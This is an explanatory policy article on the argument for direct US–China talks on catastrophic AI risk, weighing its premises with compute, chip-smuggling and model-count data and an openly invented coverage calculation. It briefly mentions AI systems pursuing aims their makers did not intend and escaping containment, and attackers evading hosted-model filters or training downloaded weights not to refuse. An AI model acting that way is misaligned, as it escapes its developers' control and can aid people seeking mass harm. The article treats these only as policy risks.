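# The frontier-duopoly argument for direct US–China talks on AI risk

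## The argument and the premises it rests on

The frontier-duopoly argument is a case for direct talks between the United States and China on the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Its name comes from the economic term for a market with only two sellers. American and Chinese firms build nearly all of the most capable AI models, and most of the specialised chips that train and run those models are in the two countries. Some officials and scholars therefore conclude that a channel between Washington and Beijing would address most of the danger without the years of bargaining that a worldwide treaty takes.

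The US and Chinese governments held their first official meeting on AI risks in 2024. The US Treasury secretary invoked the idea of a duopoly in May 2026, when he announced new discussions. In September, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a channel that the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Proponents of the duopoly argument tend to treat several separate claims as one, though some are much better supported than others.

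### Models, compute and the routes to catastrophe

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. The definition is relative, so a model can stop being a frontier model within a year without losing any abilities. Developers train and run these models using computing power ("compute"), which comes mostly from specialised chips.

Many developers keep a model's weights (its trained parameters) on servers they control and let customers send it requests. The developer of such a hosted model can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Other developers publish the weights. Anyone can then download the open-weight model, run it on their own machines and alter it, for instance by training it not to refuse requests. The developer cannot recall it once it has been downloaded.

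Three routes to catastrophe matter most here. The first is loss of control during development, where a laboratory trains a model that pursues aims its makers did not intend, and they fail to contain it. The second is misuse of a hosted model, where a customer gets past the developer's filters and obtains help with something such as a pathogen or an attack on a power grid. The third is misuse of a downloaded model for the same ends, where the attacker runs the weights privately and the developer cannot see what they are doing.

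### The early form of the argument

Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, set out an early, full version of the argument in *Foreign Affairs* on 13 October 2023. *The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison, 2023) urged President Joe Biden and Xi to discuss AI face to face within weeks, around a Pacific summit in San Francisco that November.

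They argue that only the United States and China have the talent, research institutes and mass computing capacity to train the most sophisticated models, which gives the two a "narrow window of opportunity" to set guidelines against the most dangerous advances and applications. The window is narrow because AI advances and spreads too fast for the decades-long negotiations of the nuclear age, and because restraints must be in place before states build AI into their security structures. So the two leaders should begin talks at once, each telling the other how he assesses the risks, what his country does to prevent catastrophic applications, and how it keeps its companies from exporting the risks.

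Kissinger and Allison use the Cold War as a precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies, but "as duopolists" they shared an interest in stopping the rapid spread of the bomb to states that could threaten them both. Each also feared that a rogue group in the other's territory might get a weapon, so they told each other how they secured their arsenals. The centrepiece of this cooperation was the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which 186 countries have promised not to build nuclear arsenals. Almost eight decades after Hiroshima, only nine states had the bomb.

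Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, but that is still seven more than the two superpowers. Britain and France, both close American allies, chose to build their own despite the US security guarantee, and China had them too by the time of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This history supports the claim that two dominant powers can slow the spread of a technology, but it gives weaker support to the claim that they can stop it.

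The comparison with nuclear weapons may also hold only in part. Nuclear weapons are physical objects that inspectors can count, and they need a large industrial base, whereas AI is digital and its deployment is hard for outsiders to observe. Governments led the work on the bomb, but private companies are far ahead of any government effort in AI. Kissinger and Allison point out these differences themselves. They reasonably treat the speed of AI as a reason to start early, but that speed also shortens how long any arrangement between two countries could last.

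### The argument in 2026

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, restated the case at the start of the year in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026). He calls the United States and China the world's only AI superpowers and says that they must therefore engage each other directly. That engagement began under Biden, when diplomats and experts from both sides met in Geneva in 2024. That November, Biden and Xi jointly affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan's list of dangers is longer than the three routes above and includes terrorists with AI-designed bioweapons, military systems that set off a war by accident, a market crash caused by automated trading, and, further off, a powerful system with aims its creators never intended.

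The Trump administration picked up the phrase on 14 May 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television during Trump's visit to Beijing that "the two AI superpowers are going to start talking". In the interview, covered in CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026), Bessent described a protocol on best practices that would keep the models away from "nonstate actors", such as terrorists or criminal gangs. Lawder's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Reuters, 2026) gives the same purpose for the protocol.

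Bessent added a condition that is absent from the 2023 version. He told CNBC that the talks were possible because the United States was ahead, and he doubted that the same discussions would take place if China had the lead. Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026, says that American laboratories are six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones and that the United States has roughly seven times as much compute. If American willingness to talk depends on that lead, a Chinese advance could end the talks even though the reasons for them would remain.

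The argument often comes with the claim that the United States and China control 90% of global computing power. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said this at a New York event in early June, according to *The Great AI Divide* (Chandran, 2026). How well the figure supports the argument depends a good deal on what it counts and where it comes from.

Chinese leaders have used similar language about joint responsibility. At the September summit in Washington, Xi said that "we have both the capability and responsibility" to develop and manage AI for good (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). According to the Chinese account of the talks, he told Trump that the two sides could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026).

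The most ambitious version came in October from the historian Niall Ferguson, the Oxford researcher Lisa Klaassen and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, again in *Foreign Affairs*. They describe two AI empires. In their account, a few American and Chinese firms hold the energy, minerals, chips and capital behind frontier AI, and every country that rents their models, cloud services or hardware comes to depend on one centre or the other, even if neither power intends to coerce anyone. *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), Huxiu's Chinese rendering of the essay, gives this account, though Huxiu's editors object to the word "empire" for China. The three see arms control as a way to ease the rivalry. The two powers would restrict models with dangerous abilities in cyberattack or biological design and set thresholds for release. They concede that monitoring would be hard.

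### Two claims that travel together

These statements mix two claims. The coverage claim is that the United States and China are the source of most catastrophic AI risk, so talks between them address most of it. The non-proliferation claim is that the two countries can together keep dangerous AI capabilities from spreading to others.

The coverage claim is about where danger originates. Its typical remedy is self-restraint, in which each government makes its own laboratories test their models, secure their weights and stop training when something goes wrong. Sullivan's worry about misaligned systems and military accidents falls under this claim because those systems would mostly be American or Chinese.

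The non-proliferation claim concerns the two governments' power over others. Bessent's protocol, for example, is meant to keep the models from groups that neither government controls. The dependence that Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt describe would give the two governments leverage over countries that need American or Chinese chips, because those countries have a reason to accept conditions on the chips' use. It would give them less leverage over a small group that has already downloaded a model, because the group needs no further deliveries to keep the file and has no diplomatic channel for receiving demands.

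Either claim can be true while the other is false. If all dangerous models came from laboratories in California and Beijing, and any competent team elsewhere could copy them within a year, coverage would be high today but the two countries would have little power to prevent spread. Conversely, other countries might already produce much of the risk, but the two powers could force them to stop by withholding chips.

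Over time, the claims do depend on each other. If dangerous abilities spread, other people become sources of risk, and the share of risk that begins in the two countries falls. A high share in 2026 is therefore a poor guide to the share in 2030 unless something limits the spread. Some measures address both the risk that begins in the two countries and the spread. For example, a rule requiring laboratories to test models before publishing their weights binds only domestic firms, but it also determines which models the rest of the world can download.

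### The four premises

Set out in full, the coverage claim needs four premises:

1. American and Chinese firms build nearly all frontier models.
2. The two countries control most of the world's compute.
3. Catastrophic risk comes mainly from the developers of frontier models.
4. Each government can bind the firms under its authority.

Counts of models give the first premise some support. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes AI as "currently bipolar" and credits the United States with 40 notable models in 2024, China with 15 and Europe with 3. The United States and China therefore account for 55 of the 58 models from these three places. However, a notable model need not be a frontier model. If "frontier" means only the very best models, the United States has close to a monopoly, since Wang estimates that it leads by six to nine months.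 China qualifies only if the definition includes models that far behind, and other countries might then qualify too, which would have to be checked.

Project Syndicate's *AI's Shadow Global Governance* (2026), a commentary from the month of the Beijing summit, disputes the picture of two players with every other country as a bystander. It attributes that picture to media coverage and describes the reality as "far more complex" and less bleak for other countries. The commentary is a reason not to treat the two dominant countries as the only players, but it is not evidence that a third country has a frontier model.

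The premise about compute uses the distribution of chips as something closer to a forecast of who could reach the frontier next, while a list of today's best models shows who is there now. Segal's shares for May 2025, about 75% for the United States and 15% for China, add up to the same 90% that Winter-Levy gave a year later. The premise is weakened by the word "control", because a government may have authority over a chip that is on its soil, that a domestic company owns, or that needed its licence to be exported, and different governments may have these kinds of authority over the same chip. The forecast also assumes that reaching the frontier will continue to take a great deal of compute.

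Proponents offer the least argument for the premise that catastrophic risk comes mainly from frontier developers. Kissinger and Allison assume, without arguing for it, that those who can train the most sophisticated models are also those who can prevent the most dangerous applications. This assumption needs little defence when the risk is loss of control during development. If the danger lies in systems more capable than any before them, it will appear first in the laboratories that build those systems.

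Misuse differs because a person who wants to make a pathogen needs only a model good enough for that purpose, which may be well short of the best available. The level of ability that makes a model dangerous stays roughly the same while the frontier advances, so some time after the first laboratory reaches that level, models behind the frontier will reach it too. Their developers may be smaller, more numerous and in other countries. Sullivan in effect grants this when he ties the terrorist threat to capabilities that "advance and diffuse". Some of his other examples, such as lethal drones and automated trading, may not need a frontier model at all. The premise therefore holds well for one route to catastrophe, but for misuse it holds only while developers behind the frontier remain below the dangerous level.

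The remaining premise is that governments have power over their firms. Charlie Andrade, a student at the University of Kansas, defends it at length in China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a runner-up in an essay contest. Andrade compares AI with the trade war, in which American tariffs and export controls failed to pull companies out of China because there were too many firms with too many ways around the rules. China's share of direct US imports fell by eight percentage points between 2017 and 2024, but total imports kept rising as firms shifted sourcing to Vietnam, Mexico and Taiwan. The US export controls of 2019 had to contend with some 50,000 exporters. Frontier AI, by Andrade's count, comes from perhaps two dozen organisations across both countries, most of them close to the state, and a government can summon their chief executives by name.

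The small number of firms helps enforcement because a government can find them, but it is weaker evidence that the government can make them obey. Andrade's own examples suggest that this is difficult. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, insisted on guarantees about military use, and the Pentagon responded by banning Claude, which punished the company without changing its terms. Chinese laboratories sell access to their models in South-East Asia and the Middle East, where neither Washington nor Beijing has direct oversight. Andrade worries most about open-weight models, because anyone can run them anonymously, and expects the opportunity to impose binding rules to disappear as they spread. Sullivan also sees the number of competing private developers in the United States as a complication that nuclear diplomats never faced.

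None of this shows that the two governments lack the power to bind their firms. A state that can license exports, inspect data centres and prosecute executives has strong means of doing so. The premise requires only that a government *could* bind its firms, which is plausible for the large developers of hosted models. It is weakest for publishers of weights, because the government has to act before publication and can't recall the model through the firm afterwards.

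### Necessary or enough

The argument can lead to two conclusions, which people often conflate. The weaker one is that no agreement on AI works without the United States and China. The stronger one is that an agreement between those two countries is enough.

The modest conclusion needs few assumptions. If either country has a large share of the world's frontier developers and chips, a treaty without that country leaves its developers unrestricted, and its rivals will hesitate to restrict their own. This would be true even if a third of all catastrophic risk came from elsewhere. The strong conclusion requires all four premises to hold for as long as the danger lasts.

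Kissinger and Allison make the modest version of the argument, in which US–China discussions would "form only part of the emerging global conversation", alongside the United Nations and a British summit that autumn. In the longer run they want a global order for AI, formal negotiations that begin among the countries with advanced programmes, and an agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites. In their plan, the two powers go first because they can move fastest. The New York Times column *The one danger that should unite the US and China* also refers to two AI superpowers and proposes a similar sequence, in which the pair should collaborate on a shared level of trust while they compete, and then extend the system further.

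When Sullivan says that there is no substitute for direct engagement between the governments, he is contrasting official talks with unofficial ones between academics and business people. He does not compare a bilateral channel with a wider one. Senator James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican who supports the administration's approach, told Semafor that the United States and China were "the two innovators" and that he hoped for "some kind of international agreement".

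Few proponents, then, say outright that two governments are enough. The claim worth testing is the intermediate one, that a bilateral channel would cover *most* of the risk. Because this is a claim about quantity, it helps to specify what would need to be measured.

### Coverage as a sum

Coverage is the share of catastrophic AI risk that arises from actors whom the US or Chinese government could bind. To calculate it, divide the total risk into routes that do not overlap. Each route *i* has a share *s* of the total risk, and the shares add up to 1. Each also has a reach *r*, the fraction of that route's risk that the two governments can get at through the people and firms under their authority. Coverage is the sum of the products:

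C = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … + sₙrₙ

Nobody has reliable values for these quantities. The numbers in the following example are invented, and serve only to show how the sum behaves.

| Route | Share of risk | Reach | Contribution | Reach if governments check weights before release | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control during development | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.475 | 0.95 | 0.475 |
| Misuse through hosted models | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
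| Misuse of downloaded models | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| **Coverage** | | | **0.685** | | **0.925** |

In the first case, the governments can bind nearly all the developers whose models might escape control or be used by an attacker through a company's servers. They can do little about people who run downloaded weights in private, so the reach on that route is 0.1 and coverage is 0.685. In the second case, both governments require a check before any developer publishes weights, and they block the release of models that fail. This raises the reach on downloaded models to 0.9 and coverage to 0.925.

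Almost the whole difference between a fair result and a very good one therefore depends on the decision to release weights. Even with perfect reach over development and hosted models, coverage would reach only 0.73 if there were no check on releases.

Coverage also depends on how the total risk is divided among the three routes. If a tenth of the total risk moves from loss of control to downloaded models, again with no check on releases, coverage falls from 0.685 to 0.6. It drops below one half once downloaded models account for about 52% of all risk, if the other two routes keep their proportions. People who agree on every fact about chips and laboratories can therefore still disagree about the coverage claim, with those who most fear loss of control accepting it and those who most fear terrorists using downloaded models rejecting it.

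Participation by both governments also matters most for a check on releases. If only one government requires the check and developers in the other country publish equally capable models, an attacker can download an unchecked model, and the reach on that route stays close to 0.1. Likewise, one capable publisher in a third country could undo a check that Washington and Beijing both enforce.

The military accidents Sullivan mentions do not fit any of the three routes, and a fuller calculation would give them a separate row. Their reach would be high as long as the armed forces involved are American or Chinese, which would raise coverage. Dangerous models from laboratories in other countries would lower it.

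Coverage is an upper limit, because it counts all the risk that two governments could reduce if they agreed and then enforced the agreement. Many of the objections to talks concern those two conditions. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, told Semafor that he was not sure China was a trustworthy partner and that a channel would probably lead to theft of intellectual property. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI as a means of global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. Even proposals that favor talks can be modest. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, written before the May meeting, backed official communication channels, non-binding guidelines and limited sharing of information about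 incidents. If such an agreement removed a tenth of the risk within reach, it would remove just under 7% of the total risk in the first invented case.

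## Who holds the chips and trains the largest models

The United States and China together hold about 82% of the world's AI chips, according to the most recent public count, somewhat less than the 90% that Winter-Levy and others cite. The count, from *Geopolitics of AI* by the research institute Epoch AI, puts 72% of AI compute since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China. The remaining 18% or so is in third countries, including the Gulf states and Europe.

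### Where the chips are

Companies rarely disclose exactly where they have installed their chips, but most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan and have to cross a border to reach a data centre. Customs officers record the type of goods, their value and the countries involved. Epoch AI's database, released in October 2026, uses these records to estimate how much computing power each country has received. Chips that a country makes for itself never pass through customs, so the database adds an estimate of domestic production. The Chinese 10% therefore includes chips from Huawei, China's biggest AI chip developer, as well as imports from American designers such as Nvidia.

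Customs records are awkward to use for this purpose because the tariff code for servers covers ordinary office machines as well as AI systems, so analysts have to tell them apart by price. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) calculate in *No Red Flags*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that servers in the Indonesian and Malaysian trade average $350,000 to $450,000 each, a price that only AI servers could explain. Two countries can also record the same shipment differently. China records the country where the goods were made, while Taiwan records the country it ships them to. A server that goes from Taiwan to China through Malaysia is therefore listed as an import from Taiwan in China's records and as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China.

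Some of the chips that seem to be in third countries may be in China. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Some of the American 72% may also be in China, since Nanos and colleagues believe the United States is the largest source of re-exported chips. Such errors probably move a few percentage points between countries and would not change their ranking.

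The 90% figure very probably comes from an older dataset. In May 2025, Epoch AI put about three-quarters of the performance of the world's GPU clusters (large groups of linked AI chips) in the United States and 15% in China. Segal uses the same shares for the same month, and they add up to 90%. But the dataset listed only clusters that researchers had identified from news reports, company announcements and similar sources. Epoch AI estimated that it covered only 10–20% of the world's total cluster performance. The 90% is a share of the clusters in the dataset, but people now quote it as a share of all computing power.

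The gaps in such a list are unlikely to be random, because American companies advertise their large data centres to investors, whereas Chinese operators have reasons to keep quiet about theirs. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used the same Epoch data through July 2025, treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. The fall from 15% to 10% between the two counts may therefore reflect the change in method more than any change in China.

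The list of clusters and the customs data both put the American share at close to three-quarters. They differ more on third countries, which have 10% in the list and 18% in the customs data. The customs data deserve more weight because they do not depend on anyone announcing a data centre. These shares also go out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power that chip makers sell each quarter doubles about every nine months, so the newest chips soon provide more computing power than all those installed before them.

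### Location, ownership and use

GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026) describes AI infrastructure as "largely controlled by just two nations". Counting the machines located in each country supports only part of that claim, because a government also has authority over its own companies' machines abroad and may be able to stop a customer from renting machines owned by someone else.

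Counts of chip ownership usually use H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing power. The conversion uses each chip's highest rated speed for a basic type of calculation, so it leaves out differences in memory and software. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which run the largest data centres) owned 71% of the total, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies owned just over 5%, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers and a smaller share than in earlier years.

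The hyperscalers' 71% is close to the 72% of compute located in the United States only by coincidence. The hyperscalers also run data centres abroad, and other American companies, such as Elon Musk's xAI, own many chips at home. American companies must therefore own more than 71%, so Washington has some authority over part of the 18% in third countries.

Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026), so ownership does not show who trains the largest models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates, more tentatively, that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Anthropic probably over a million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. These three and the labs inside Google and Meta are the world's five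 best-resourced developers, and all are American. Together they probably used less than half of global AI compute. The rest ran recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, open-weight models, scientific software and other workloads.

| Measure | American share | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| Location, identified clusters only (May 2025) | About 75% | 15% |
| Location, from customs and production data (since 2022) | 72% | About 10% |
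| Ownership (end of 2025) | 71% for five hyperscalers alone | Just over 5%, without smuggled chips |
| Use by the five best-resourced laboratories (end of 2025) | Under 50% | None of the five is Chinese |

Use matters most for the coverage claim, since the danger comes from what people train and run on the chips, but it is also the hardest of the three to measure. A frontier laboratory's share could change fast without any chips changing owners, because cloud companies can rent more of their existing machines to it. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together started at 20% of the world's compute and kept outgrowing the total at that rate, they would use about 80% within five years. This is an illustration, not a forecast, but such a shift would concentrate much more of the world's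 compute in two firms that Washington can regulate.

The company running a model may also not be the company that made it. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services help Chinese models spread. This extends American reach in one respect, because Washington could regulate an American cloud company that offers a Chinese model even though it has no authority over the developer.

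### How much compute China has

China's share is just over 5% by ownership and about 10% by location. The main reason for the difference is probably smuggling, which the ownership count leaves out.

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many chips reached China anyway, using evidence from both the supply end and the Chinese end of the trade. For the supply end, it counts the chips that indictments and press investigations allege were diverted or went missing, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Two cases account for most of them. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, and Bloomberg's reporting suggests that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, has tens of thousands fewer chips in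 its Malaysian data centres than it imported. The estimate then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. For the Chinese end, it multiplies the number of grey-market dealers by the volume each one sells.

Estimating from the supply end gives a median of about 530,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, and estimating from the dealers' end gives about 700,000. Combining them gives 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Most of the uncertainty comes from the share of smuggling that is detected. The model uses a range of 10% to 80% for this share, with a central value of about 25% that draws on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Another equally defensible guess would change the total substantially.

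Other estimates are of a similar size. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk reached 452,000 by extending earlier work from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Epoch's model of the dealers borrows from the same work, so the two estimates are not independent. Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, who have their own supply-chain data, write that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity for its 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At that ratio, 1.5 gigawatts would be about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, towards the top of Epoch's range, although the SemiAnalysis figure dates from late 2026, when more chips had had time to arrive.

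The smuggled chips are already in the world total of 20 million, since chip makers sold them to somebody, but they are counted under the wrong owner. The median estimate of 660,000 smuggled chips is about 3% of that total, so counting them as China's raises the Chinese share from just over 5% to between 8% and 9%. The low end of the estimate would give about 7% and the high end about 13%, so the 10% in the customs data is well within the range.

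This leaves a gap of one or two percentage points at the median. Smuggling may exceed the median estimate, sales that Washington licensed in 2026 may have added to the Chinese total, and the two methods may convert chips into computing power differently. The later date of the customs count does not explain the gap, because China's own chips make up less than 5% of new supply in 2026. The gap matters little for the duopoly argument, and 10% is a reasonable working figure for the compute inside China.

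Chinese companies also rent compute abroad, which neither the ownership figure nor the smuggling estimate includes. Until recently this was generally legal, so a Chinese developer could train a model in Malaysia on Nvidia chips it was not allowed to buy. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop this. According to WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*, the rule also requires licences for chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Nanos and colleagues note that a Chinese company may still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

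In *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note of 2 December 2026, Rhodium Group tries to count all the compute Chinese firms can use, wherever it is. It estimates that the United States has about six times that amount installed. If the United States has 72% of the world's compute, Chinese firms could use about 12%. This figure is rough because it combines two organisations' estimates, but it suggests that renting does not greatly change the balance. The sixfold ratio is also fairly close to the sevenfold American lead that Wang describes.

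### What China can build for itself

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates its capacity from the cooling units visible in satellite images. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the size and number of the coolers indicate how much power the building can supply to its chips. Cottier and Bye excluded one group of buildings because it had few coolers and was therefore unlikely to hold AI systems. They checked the others for signs of operation, such as water vapour above a cooling tower or the coloured blur of a moving fan. They then used records of Huawei's sales to infer which chips were probably inside.

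Huawei's Horinger data centre has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much. After a broad search of Chinese sites, Cottier and Bye found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, which would still be about an eighth of Colossus 2's current capacity.

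Horinger is small by the standards of 2026, but this one Chinese site has most of the computing power that OpenAI, the leading American laboratory, had in total at the end of 2023. OpenAI then had about 100,000 H100-equivalents. The computing power needed to train a model with a given level of danger does not depend on the size of the largest data centre, so the large gap between Horinger and Colossus 2 is weak evidence of whether Horinger could train a dangerous model.

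Chip production is the larger constraint on China. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equal in computing power to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia makes 5.9 million, equal to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power, and no more than about 6% across the range of estimates. Nvidia alone will ship more computing power in 2026 than all chip makers had sold by the end of 2025.

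The immediate bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies an AI chip with data fast enough to keep it working. China makes little of it. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips for 2026, roughly 510,000 rely on memory that the company stockpiled or smuggled from abroad, and about half use a slower kind. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out during the year. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

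China's share of world compute will probably fall further, then, unless it can import, smuggle or rent more American chips. Washington can influence all three through licences and enforcement. The word "control" in the usual duopoly argument is therefore misleading, because the United States has considerable power over China's part of the supposed duopoly as well as its own. That power is incomplete, as the smuggling figures show, and depends partly on cooperation from the countries that make the chips.

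### Counting models

Chip holdings indicate only who could train a frontier model, so the premise that American and Chinese firms build nearly all of them needs separate evidence. Segal cites counts of notable models in which Europe is far behind the United States and China. These counts come from Stanford University's annual AI Index, which draws on Epoch's database of notable models, so the Index and the database are not independent evidence. A model can qualify for the database by setting a record on a recognised benchmark, attracting many citations, having historical importance or being widely used, and a small scientific model counts as much as the most expensive chatbot.

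These criteria probably favour developers who publish in English and whose products Western researchers know, so some models from China and other countries may be missing. A count of notable models is good evidence that two countries do most of the important work in AI, but poor evidence of how far ahead either one is.

Training compute would be a better measure of who is at the frontier, because it excludes small models. But the developers of the leading closed models have mostly stopped disclosing it, and Epoch AI has limited data on such models after early 2025. Any precise national split of frontier training compute in 2026 would therefore depend heavily on guesses about the most important models. The compute available to each laboratory is a substitute, and by that measure the top five are all American. However, it measures how much compute a laboratory could use rather than how much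 went into any single model, and the laboratories with the most compute do not necessarily have the best models.

The lead in models also seems smaller than the lead in chips. If a stock of chips triples every year, a sevenfold advantage equals a little under two years of growth, yet Wang puts American laboratories six to nine months ahead. Chinese developers evidently get more out of their chips than the national totals suggest, or learn enough from American work to lower their costs.

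### Whether two such unequal powers form a duopoly

The United States has 72% of the compute and China has 10%, which looks more like one dominant country and a distant second than a duopoly. If so, diplomacy may be unnecessary, because Washington could regulate its own laboratories and data centres without asking anything of Beijing. If risk were proportional to compute, American rules would cover 72% of it, and Chinese participation would add only 10 percentage points.

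With the invented figures used to illustrate the coverage formula, this objection is strong in some cases and fails in others. Suppose the reachable risk from development and hosted models is split between the two countries in proportion to their compute. With no check on the release of weights, American rules alone would cover about 0.61 of all risk and the two governments together would cover 0.685, so Beijing's participation would add less than 0.08.

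If both governments checked weights before release, coverage would be 0.925. An American check alone would add almost nothing to the 0.61 while Chinese laboratories published comparable models, so Chinese participation would be worth about 0.32, four times as much. The objection is therefore reasonable for hosted models and for accidents in American laboratories, but it fails for open-weight models, because a country with a tenth of the world's chips can undo the other's precautions.

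Risk is also not simply proportional to compute, because a laboratory needs only enough chips to train a dangerously capable model, whatever share of the world's total they represent. Including the median estimate of smuggled chips, China had roughly 1.7 to 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, compared with about 1.7 million for OpenAI. China's chips are spread over many companies and sites, so no single Chinese laboratory could necessarily match OpenAI. But 10% of the world's compute would be enough for at least one very large developer if a government or a market concentrated it.

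Defenders of bilateral talks also reply on political grounds that American rules would cover most of the risk only if the United States adopted them, and that each side cites the other as its reason not to slow down. Bessent cited China in this way on 8 September 2026. Rhodium Group finds the same reasoning among American supporters of tight export controls, including Anthropic, who hold that the United States can pace its own development only if China slows down in parallel. If American politicians do make restraint conditional on China's, a Chinese commitment would affect much more than China's 10% share, because it would also make restraint possible over the American 72%.

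How far to accept this reply depends on how much of the lead the restraint would use up. A country with a lead of six months or more can require tests that delay a release by three weeks and still be ahead, so Chinese competition is a weak excuse for avoiding measures of that size. But a year-long pause could use up the whole lead in models, and a government that cared about the lead would want something from Beijing first.

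Supporters of tight controls would meet the condition that China must slow down by taking away its access to chips, rather than through talks. Rhodium Group estimates that strictly enforcing controls against smuggling and remote access, and ending licences for Nvidia's H200 chip, would double the American advantage from six times to twelve times in 2027. By 2030 it could be from five to seventeen times, depending mostly on how well China expands its own production. Under a more permissive policy that let Chinese firms rent from American cloud companies, the advantage would peak at seven times in 2027 and fall to between three and five times by 2030.

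Controls would thus give Washington more room to slow down for a few years without Beijing's agreement. They would do little about weights that Chinese laboratories have already published, and they might make Beijing less willing to agree to checks on future ones. Rhodium expects neither policy in full and thinks a muddled path between the two is most likely, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation.

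## DeepSeek and the cost of reaching the frontier

American laboratories are much further ahead in chips than in models. DeepSeek, a laboratory in Hangzhou, China, is the best-known developer to come close to the frontier with few chips. It reported in late 2024 that the final training of a leading model had cost less than $6 million. If that were the full cost of reaching the frontier, many companies outside the United States and China could afford it, and the two governments would soon face developers over whom they had no authority.

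### From V3 to V4

DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model, in December 2024. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. Within a week, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store, and Nvidia's market value briefly fell by more than $600 billion, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

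For the rest of that spring DeepSeek mostly refined the same design. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) counts six models built on it by the middle of 2025. DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026 in two sizes, V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and V4-Flash with 284 billion. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company estimates from reasoning tests that V4-Pro is about three to six months behind the best models. Although DeepSeek is judging its own product, its estimate is not far from the six to nine months that Wang gives for Chinese laboratories in general. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) had predicted that China would probably match American models during 2025. On either estimate, that prediction was too early.

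DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. Nvidia designed the H800 to fall just within the 2022 US export limits, and RAND blames errors in those rules for DeepSeek's rise.

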